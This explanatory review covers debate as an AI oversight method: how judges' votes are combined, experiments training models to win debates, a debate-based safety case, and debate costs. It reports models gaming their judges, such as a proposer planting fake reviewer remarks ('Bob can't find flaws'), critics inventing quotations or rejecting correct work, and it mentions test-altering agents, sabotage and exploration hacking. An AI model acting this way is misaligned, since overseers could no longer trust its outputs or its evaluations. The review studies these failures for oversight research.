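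Mixing models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they provided about as much information as two independent votes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries of three or four models never reliably beat the best single judge. A jury of three language models also repeated 82 of 83 confident mistakes made by a different kind of judging model. Some of those may be errors in the answer key, but given such close agreement, a jury seems unlikely to catch what one judge misses.

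Human judges' errors seem more independent than models' errors. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

Most of that 19-point gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Individually, the same people improved by 13 points, and a majority vote exaggerates that change because it lowers accuracy that is below 50% and raises accuracy that is above 50%. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, people were right 59% of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups' majorities achieved. Weighting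 votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more of the 72 groups, too few to prove that it is better.

Confidence may be more useful for deciding which verdicts to discard. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of people overall. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but this would discard many debates, since only 28% of verdicts remained at a threshold of 85%.

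Discussing a debate with other judges did not make people more accurate. After groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about 5 points. When a person discussed the debate with two models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three and seven models. Voting did not significantly improve accuracy, with or without confidence weights, and neither did adding judges. But the researchers had told a narrow majority of each panel what to believe, and in half the panels that belief was false. Judges that keep their assigned belief vote for it, so the panels' accuracy could hardly move far from 50%. The experiment confirms that voting preserves an error most members share, but it is a poor test of panels whose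 models have not been told what to believe.

Discussion between model judges lowered accuracy in some panels and raised it in others. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view, and those who were right switched more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given those judges different demographic profiles, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

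How to combine verdicts is still an open problem, and UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, includes how to weight responses in its research agenda. Averaging scores is especially fragile, because a single corrupted judge can shift the average by any amount, as Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL*. They propose a more robust way to combine scores.

AICET found that when judges approve too many answers, majority voting helps only slightly, and treating an answer as suspect if even a few judges object works better. Suppose each of three judges independently spots 30% of wrong answers. A majority vote would catch 22% of them, fewer than one judge alone, while a rule that one objection is enough would catch 66%. If each judge also objects to 5% of right answers, the one-objection rule would reject 14% of them. The rule would catch fewer wrong answers if the judges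 tended to miss the same ones.

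## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Training a model through debate can stop it from learning to fool its judge, though so far this has worked only on mathematics problems and with a tight limit on how much the critic may write. In an August 2026 Google DeepMind study, debate training produced slightly more accurate models than training on a judge's verdicts alone, and its models stayed accurate as training went on. But in another attempt the critic learned to persuade the judge that correct answers were wrong, and in a third the models hardly learned anything.

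### Why training is harder on the judge

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method, but most experiments only measure how often a judge errs when the models arguing haven't been trained to win. Training makes judging harder, because over thousands of debates a model can learn to favour the arguments that the judge gets wrong. A judge who is right nine times in ten when training begins may be much less accurate by the end.

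In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's reward is the share *r* of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. This formula doesn't reward the critic for telling the truth. The critic can gain by showing why a wrong solution is wrong, but when the solution is right, it can gain only by misleading the judge.

In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They care whether the proposer learns to write better solutions. They also hope to prevent bad habits from spreading. A coding agent rewarded for altering the tests it should pass might learn to disregard its users' wishes more generally, but a critic could point out the cheating before the judge rewards it.

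### Early attempts with hidden stories

Anthropic described an early attempt at this training in its debate update of autumn 2023. It started from versions of its Claude 2 model and trained on 1,586 QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. One model wrote an argument for each of the two answers without seeing the opposing argument. Its reward for each argument was the judge's score for that answer minus the score for the other answer.

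The model learned to write more convincing arguments. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. They tested every version of the judge on the same range of debaters, so this gain came from the judge's own training. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a clearer link between debate training and accuracy. The debater was a small model, Llama 3 8B, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech and trained the debater to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.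 This training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. The same kind of training made a consultant more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, so the judge may have gained mainly from seeing more evidence. Replying to the opponent seems to have added little, since judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two cases that the model had written separately.

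Still, training against an opponent seemed to affect what the model learned. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in their training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

### Mathematics with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues chose a task in which the judge sees everything except the debaters' private reasoning. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

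The study compared debate with plain RLAIF, where the judge reads only the solution, and with training on verified answers, which gives a rough upper bound on accuracy. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| What decides the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading the solution (plain RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and one critique (debate) | 74.7% |
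| A comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate's share of the distance between plain RLAIF and the ceiling comes to

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is less certain than the 2-point gain it is based on. The ceiling comes from a single training run, and its 95% interval extends down to 75.85%. If the true ceiling were that low, debate would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates their statistical confidence.

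With plain RLAIF, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. A developer with an answer key could stop plain RLAIF at its peak, where accuracy was only 2 points lower than with debate. But debate is meant for situations without an answer key, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked.

### Measuring whether the judge is being fooled

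A rising reward may mean better solutions or a more gullible judge. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. With *TP* for correct solutions accepted, *TN* for wrong ones rejected, *FP* for wrong ones accepted and *FN* for correct ones rejected,

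MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.73 and the MCC is 0.58. The model then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.93 although the solutions are no better, and the MCC drops to 0.25.

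Under plain RLAIF the judge's MCC fell steadily. Under debate it stayed stable for much longer.

### How the baseline fooled its judge

Without an opponent, the model learned to write the judge's opinion into its own solution, in comments that seemed to come from the judge or from a critic who had found no errors. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

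In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, over the course of a day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model counted every combination of the first seven letters that might remain, treated letter 9 as always typed first, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

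But letter 9 may arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it already. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can be in any of *k* + 1 positions among them or be absent, which gives *k* + 2 possibilities. The total over every possible set of remaining letters is 704. The model then wrote remarks from an imaginary critic called Bob ("Bob can't find flaws") and added the words "Easy win". The judge repeated the faulty argument step by step and accepted it.

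Using a stronger judge may not solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B learned to fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, when given enough training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, describes a similar failure in models trained against their own verdicts without reference answers.

Such tricks also carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their problems for training, the model trained on verified answers did noticeably worse on new problems. The model trained against the judge lost much less of its ability to win rewards on them. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

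### What the critic learned

Debate removed most of these behaviours from the proposer's solutions, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Some of the critic's objections were the kind that debate is meant to produce. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It calculated a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed that the numbers could reach it. The critic replied in under 100 words that they could not, because the equation they must satisfy would then have one real solution instead of three. The judge ruled against the proposer.

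The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. It was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late training it rarely conceded, because it got no reward for conceding. A version with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

The reward also overrode more extreme instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes, it did so at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training, it solved the problems normally, with or without a critic, and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a mild test. The reward might not so easily override a harmful goal that a model had acquired through training.

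The 150-word limit on critiques was essential. In early runs without it, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer must prepare for any objection. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, though at 150 the critic became more aggressive and used more bold type. However, a 150-word limit leaves too little room to explain some real errors.

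Part of the difficulty is the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic based on the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely.

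### When a rebuttal was worth having

An extra round, in which the proposer answered the critic, helped a weakened judge but not the normal one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its verdicts then held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With a rebuttal, the proposer trained by this judge came close to the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone.

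This is some of the best evidence that later rounds can matter, but the transcripts are less encouraging than the scores. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied in capital letters. Still, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics after reading both, which the researchers consider a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

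### A critic that won too often

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, and with a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, it rose further under debate than when the proposer argued alone. But the judge got worse as training went on, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

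A proposer can improve while its judge deteriorates, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A judge that accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones is terrible, but correct solutions still get higher rewards on average, so the proposer learns to write them. Training fails when wrong solutions start to get rewards as high as correct ones, and a critic that persuades the judge to reject everything moves training closer to that point.

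Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge them well, so they think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave it something to learn. The model Kenton and colleagues trained had harder problems and more room to improve. The length limit may also have affected the results, since 768 tokens is nearly 600 words, about four times what Kenton and colleagues allowed their critic. Nobody has tested the two set-ups with only the length limit changed.

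### Does the critic need training at all?

If a fixed critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of the expense and most of the critic's undesirable behaviour. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored them. To approximate training with less compute, the researchers then calculated how the scores would change if each side could pick the best of several attempts.

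If there are *N* solutions and the judge ranks one of them *k*th from the bottom, the chance that it comes out as the best of *n* random draws is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the one the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of being picked in a single draw and an 18% chance when the best of ten draws is kept. Raising *n*, the number of draws, therefore imitates a proposer that has become better at getting high scores from the judge. Reversing the ranking in the same formula imitates a critic that has become better at lowering the proposer's score.

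On programming problems, picking solutions the judge scored highly made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. But making the critic choose its most damaging critique added almost nothing on programming problems, grid puzzles or formal proofs. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques usually helped much more than picking the most damaging one.

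Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. The researchers also gave the proposer enough extra thinking tokens to match the longest debate. Debate still did better than the extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how little the judge could check. In a programming problem, a counter moves at random between neighbouring points of a tree, and the program must give the average number of moves until the counter has visited every point. If the tree is just a centre with two neighbours and the counter starts at the centre, the answer is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The program's formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6, so the formula seemed correct, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance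 of being right. In another, the critic calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment count this as a successful counterexample, although the critic reached the right verdict with a wrong figure.

Kenton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about fixed critics, because in their preliminary runs a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than plain RLAIF. Both findings may be right. Arcadia Alignment's method selects answers separately for each question, so the proposer cannot learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the others. Real training allows this, and a fixed critic may not recognise a trick that did not exist when training began. Arcadia's main experiment also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

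### An attempt at prover-estimator training

The proof behind prover-estimator debate does not show that training can find the strategies it relies on. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to find them with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions. Stronger models acted as an oracle and judged the prover's subclaims, and the researchers scored the estimator's probabilities against those verdicts.

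Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%, even though it could read the story, and its error kept fluctuating. The prover's rewards were mostly negative or near zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, but their results don't establish this. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training, so the experiment gives little evidence of what the incentives would have led it to do. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. A more direct explanation is that the models could not yet break down arguments or estimate probabilities well enough to learn from the rewards. Guan and Hou themselves suggest training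 the estimator on clean subclaims before the debates begin.

The experiments since 2025 differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | Debaters | Task | How the debaters improved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Hard competition mathematics | Training, critiques of up to 150 words | Accuracy rose and the judge held up |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Easier competition mathematics | Training, turns of up to 768 tokens | Accuracy rose but the judge got worse |
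| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Programming, puzzles, formal proofs | Selection among many attempts | A critic helped, a better critic hardly more |
| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Questions about stories | Training on subclaims and probabilities | Almost no learning |

All of these tasks have answers that somebody can check. Debate training is meant for work such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents, where a plausible but wrong argument may be harder to expose than a mistake in algebra.

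### What the training costs

Debate training takes more steps than plain RLAIF to reach its best accuracy. To keep the two sides in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of its usual value. About half of each training batch went to the critic instead of the proposer. If progress were proportional to both the learning rate and the number of examples, the proposer would learn about eight times more slowly per step. The real relationship is more complicated, and they do not report the total extra computation.

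The system divides training updates among the turns of a debate through the way it assigns credit. For each problem, it picks one turn at random, generates everything before that turn once, and then tries several versions of the turn. It plays each version through to a verdict, but updates the model only on the chosen turn. A debate with a rebuttal has three turns to train, so critiques and rebuttals together take up two-thirds of the updates. Both roles share one set of weights, which takes half the memory of separate models but may let progress in one role interfere with the other.

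Smaller experiments are affordable. Wells and colleagues put the cost of a training run of 100 steps, each with 512 debates, at about $250. Arcadia Alignment's method avoids training, but the number of calls to the debating model multiplies with every added turn. Each question needs about 52,500 calls, which cost around $500.

Giving plain RLAIF as many training steps as debate would not make the comparison fairer, because more steps made its model worse. Instead of using debate, a developer could spend the money on a stronger judge or on a small set of verified answers to show when to stop training. None of these studies compares debate with those options on the same budget. One advantage of debate is that the expense ends with training.

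### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. The main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example with false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

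1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. With those strategies, the system's answers are almost always correct.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm.

The largest gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. To test whether their debaters had stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later critics. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly getting better. This suggests that learning had settled, though the debaters may not have found the best strategies.

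The second claim holds only if the judge has no systematic errors that a debater can exploit and the form of debate defeats obfuscated arguments. The DeepMind results are evidence against the claim for current judges, because debate worked only when the critic had a word limit. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind for this part of the case. That form of debate works only for arguments that small errors do not overturn, and they left the evidence for this condition blank.

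The third claim would require debates to continue for as long as the system is in use, with regular retraining on the verdicts. Training would therefore keep using resources after the system is deployed.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do damage. If the system takes 1,000 actions and 1% are wrong, ten will be wrong on average, so the argument holds only if sabotage needs far more than ten. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error could be part of a sabotage attempt. By that standard, current error rates are much too high, since the best debate-trained model in the DeepMind study still got a quarter of its test problems wrong. If one bad action could cause a catastrophe, the argument cannot be used, because retraining would come too late.

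## What does a multi-round debate cost?

If three models debate for five rounds and reread the whole transcript before each turn, they use about 69 times as many tokens as a single answer. At current prices, this costs about 31 times as much, or about 22 times as much with a discount for repeated text. The multiples differ because a debate uses several resources: the tokens the models write, the tokens they reread, the user's waiting time, and the judge's attention. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing groups of models with single models, keeps such quantities separate instead of adding them up, because two methods can match on one and differ widely on another.

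### Tokens written and tokens read

Suppose *K* models debate a question of *q* tokens for *R* rounds, and every message is *L* tokens long. Together they write *KRL* tokens. In round *r* the transcript already holds *K* messages from each of the *r* − 1 earlier rounds, so each model reads *q* + *K*(*r* − 1)*L* tokens before it writes. Over all models and rounds, the reading comes to

*KRq* + *K*²*L* · *R*(*R* − 1)/2.

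The first term comes from the question, which every model rereads each round. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the second term, which comes from rereading messages.

If three models debate a 200-token question for five rounds, and each message is 300 tokens long, they write 4,500 tokens in total. Each model also reads the question and all earlier messages in every round, so its prompt grows by 900 tokens a round, from 200 in the first to 3,800 in the fifth. That adds up to 10,000 tokens of reading per model and 30,000 for all three. A single answer takes 200 tokens of reading and 300 of writing, so the debate uses 34,500 tokens, as many as 69 single answers.

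Fifteen independent answers would also take 4,500 tokens to write, but the models would read only 3,000. The other 27,000 tokens they read in the debate are due to communication.

The number of tokens written grows in proportion to the number of models and rounds, while the number reread grows roughly with the square of each. Ten rounds instead of five would double the writing to 9,000 tokens and raise the reading to 127,500. Six models would read 114,000 tokens over five rounds. A two-round debate would use only 5,700 tokens in all, about a sixth of the five-round total.

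The models can also pass on only the previous round. From the second round on, each then reads the question and *K* messages, and the total is

*KRq* + *K*²*L*(*R* − 1),

or 13,800 tokens in the example. Reading now grows in proportion to the rounds, but still with the square of the number of models. A later section looks at whether anything is lost by forgetting the earlier rounds.

### Two debaters and a judge

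If each message is 300 tokens long and the question is 200, two debaters write 1,800 tokens over three rounds and read 4,800. The judge reads another 2,000 tokens, covering the question and all six messages once. If the verdict takes 300 tokens, the debate totals 6,800 tokens read and 2,100 written. Alternating turns would add 900 tokens of reading, because the second speaker in each round also reads what the first has just written.

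This is about a quarter of the tokens the larger group uses, but common features of the experiments raise the total. In the debates about hidden stories, each debater needs the story at every turn, so six turns with a 7,000-token story add 42,000 tokens of reading, several times what the debate itself uses. With 16 drafts of every argument, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters would write 28,800 tokens instead of 1,800, not counting the reading needed to choose among the drafts.

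### What researchers have measured

Wu and colleagues counted 59,500 input tokens (59,200 in their results table) for three models and five rounds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is twice the figure in the worked case because the messages were longer. Replies could be up to 1,024 tokens and, by the formula, averaged about 660. The total is a sum over 15 prompts, the longest of which would be about 8,000 tokens by their formula. No single prompt therefore has to hold the total, which they say exceeds typical context windows.

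*GroupDebate* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised accuracy on simple arithmetic from 50% to 98%, using 101 times as many tokens as one model answering alone. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 88% with 90 times as many tokens. The paper describes the arithmetic debate as three models over five rounds, but its plot has a point for five models over three rounds and none for three over five, so the numbers may have been swapped. The arithmetic multiple is unsurprising in either case, since for a very short question the formula gives 105 for three models over five rounds and 90 for five models over three.

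The gain in accuracy is out of date. An earlier version, *GroupDebate* (2024), used GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023. In the newer tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 solved all the arithmetic problems alone, using about 250 tokens for each. A debate among five copies took 29,100 tokens and could not improve on that accuracy.

The table compares a single answer with a debate of five models over three rounds. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions.

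| Study | Model | Task | Tokens, one answer | Tokens, debate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 250 | 17,100 | 68 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 940 | 61,700 | 66 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Arithmetic | 250 | 29,100 | 116 |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 874 | 19,571 | 22 |

The ratio depends on how long the answers are relative to the question and instructions. When the answers are comparatively short, rereading them adds few tokens, and the debate uses only slightly more than 15 independent calls would. This may explain the low ratio for Llama.

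Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with several independent answers instead of a single one. For each of 23 small open models, they had three copies debate for three rounds and one copy answer nine times. The two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but debate used about ten times as many prompt tokens and 3.4 times as many tokens overall. If answers are three times as long as questions, the formula closely matches these figures, giving ten times as many prompt tokens and 3.25 times as many overall.

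### Why rounds take time

All the models can write at once within a round, but none can start the next round until the slowest has finished, so the delays add up. Suppose a model writes 60 tokens per second and so takes five seconds to write a 300-token message. Five rounds then take at least 25 seconds, while 15 or even 69 independent answers take five seconds if there is enough hardware to produce them in parallel. A judge adds one more step, so a three-round debate has four steps in a row. If two debaters take turns instead of writing at once, it has seven, which nearly doubles the wait.

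Two debates with the same number of calls can therefore differ in speed. *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of models that infer product details from text and images, compares arrangements of ten calls, such as two models over five rounds and five models over two. The first arrangement has five steps in a row and the second has two. By the formula, the models also reread more messages in the first, 40 compared with 25.

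The difference in time shrinks on limited hardware, because independent answers have to share the same processors. Ferreira and colleagues ran jobs, most with 100 problems, on a workstation with two graphics cards. Debate took an average of 20 minutes per job and nine independent answers took 12, so debate took 1.6 times as long rather than three times.

A model reads much faster than it writes, because it can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to produce its reply one token at a time. Wu and colleagues measured five-round debates on one A100 graphics processor at 131 seconds per GSM8K problem with a 7-billion-parameter model and 146 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model. When a model summarised the transcript after each round, the debaters read about two-thirds less, but the times rose to 139 and 154 seconds because the model also had to write the summaries.

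### What it costs in dollars

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so rereading makes up a smaller share of the bill than of the token count. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model, one of the strongest now available, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the five-round debate among three models costs 42 cents, of which 24 cents is for reading and 18 cents is for writing. A single answer costs 1.4 cents.

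Caching lowers the cost of rereading. The provider stores the part of a prompt it has already processed and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes with Fable 5.2 costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input. Reading it back costs $0.20 per million, a fortieth of the ordinary price.

Prompt caching suits a debate transcript well, because each round adds text at the end and leaves the beginning unchanged. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends this layout. But debaters can't share a cache if their prompts open with different instructions. Caching also requires a minimum length, which AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* puts at 512 tokens for several recent Claude models. The table assumes this minimum applies, so the first round's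 200-token prompts are always at full price.

| Three models, five rounds | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 independent answers, for comparison | 2.4¢ | 18¢ | 20.4¢ |
| Full transcript, no caching | 24.0¢ | 18¢ | 42.0¢ |
| Previous round only, no caching | 11.0¢ | 18¢ | 29.0¢ |
| Full transcript, a separate cache for each model | 11.7¢ | 18¢ | 29.7¢ |
| Full transcript, one shared cache | 4.8¢ | 18¢ | 22.8¢ |

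When each model has its own cache, a message costs full price or more the first time a model reads it, and very little after that. Caching halves the cost of reading and cuts the total cost by 29%. It also removes most of the reason for dropping earlier rounds, because sending the full transcript with caching costs less than a cent more than sending only the previous round without caching.

Sharing a cache saves more, but the models in a round can't all send their requests at once, because one request has to store the new messages before the others can reuse them. A human judge who takes more than five minutes to comment between rounds can also undo the savings, because the cache expires. Storing the messages for an hour costs $16 per million tokens instead of $10.

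Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait to run in a batch. Independent answers fit into a single batch, but a five-round debate needs five batches, one after another. That delay is acceptable for a large experiment but not for a user waiting for an answer. Fast mode makes Fable 5.2 write up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which could cut the time in the earlier example from 25 seconds to ten. That is still twice as long as parallel answers take at normal speed.

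These prices also affect what counts as a fair comparison. One model could produce 15 independent answers with the same number of written tokens as the debate, or 69 with the same total number of tokens. It could produce 31 answers for the same money, or 22 if the debate uses separate caches. The next section compares debate with such alternatives.

### Hidden reasoning

The worked case leaves out the private reasoning that most current models do before they reply. The user usually passes only the reply to the other models, so this reasoning increases the amount of text the models write but not the amount they reread.

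Hidden reasoning can easily become the largest item in the bill. In a small test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 94% of the characters written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 14B were private thinking. At that ratio, a 300-token message comes with 4,700 hidden tokens. Over fifteen messages, the hidden tokens would add up to 70,500 and, at Fable 5.2's prices, add $2.82 to a debate that otherwise costs 42 cents. Separate caches would then save only about 4% of the bill. A single answer with this much reasoning costs 20 cents, so the debate costs about as much as 16 answers, or roughly one per message. The ratio comes from one small model on an artificial task and will vary widely, but for models that reason at length, rereading is a minor expense.

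Reasoning that the models do pass on gets multiplied like any other text. In the longest debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, three models could each think for up to 40,960 tokens, and the prompts in the third round reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens. This nearly filled the system's limit of 131,072 tokens, so it had to cut the replies short. With a window of about 16,000 tokens, the Qwen3.5 models lost half their accuracy because the transcript often left no room for a final answer, and the researchers got no warning that this was happening.

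A debate can also shorten the reasoning. On a set of very hard science questions, the median model generated 0.6 times as much text in debate as in nine independent answers. In the later rounds, each model started from the others' answers and reached a conclusion sooner.

### The judge's attention

When the judge is a person, the tokens may be the smallest expense. The six messages of the judged debate total about 1,350 words, which take between five and six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At an expert's rate of $60 an hour, that time costs $5.60, while the debaters' tokens cost 11 cents. Checking the arguments would take even longer.

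Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how much of a debate a judge needs to read. They define Debate Query Complexity as the minimum number of bits a judge must look up in the question and transcript to be sure of the right verdict, provided the honest side plays perfectly. This measure counts only what the judge looks up, and the transcript can be any length.

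Their method applies cross-examination to a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final result is false, at least one output must break its gate's rule, because following every rule would have produced the true result. Bob names such a gate, and the judge checks its two inputs and Alice's output against the rule. If Alice wrote that an AND gate turned 1 and 0 into 1, Bob wins.

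To name one gate out of *s*, Bob needs log₂ *s* bits, and the gate itself takes three more. The judge therefore reads at most about

log₂ *s* + 3

bits. A circuit of a million gates needs 20 bits for Bob's answer, so the total is 23. Doubling the circuit adds one bit. Alice, meanwhile, has to write a million values.

A second method saves her most of that work by using more turns. Alice and Bob start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back, until they reach a bit of the question that the judge can look up. The judge reads the whole path, which takes at most one more look-up than the circuit has layers. A million gates can fit into 20 layers, and then the debaters write about 20 bits and the judge looks up 21. But if the calculation has 10,000 steps that depend on one another, the path is that long too, and the first method, with 23 bits, is far better for the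 judge. So the judge's attention, the amount of text and the number of rounds can be traded against each other.

The result extends to every problem in PSPACE, the large class that debate can decide in theory, and the number of look-ups still grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. To show this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice write out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob point to an error in it. They also prove that the judge can hardly do better. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must look up about 20, and choosing the look-ups at random reduces that number by at most three.

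### From bits to prose

The result means that people can judge a long argument in ordinary language quickly, provided the critic points to a single place and the judge can ignore everything else. In most experiments so far, the judge read the whole transcript. The critic who refuted the tree-building program with one small case came closer to the theory, because the judge could check that case without reading the rest of the argument.

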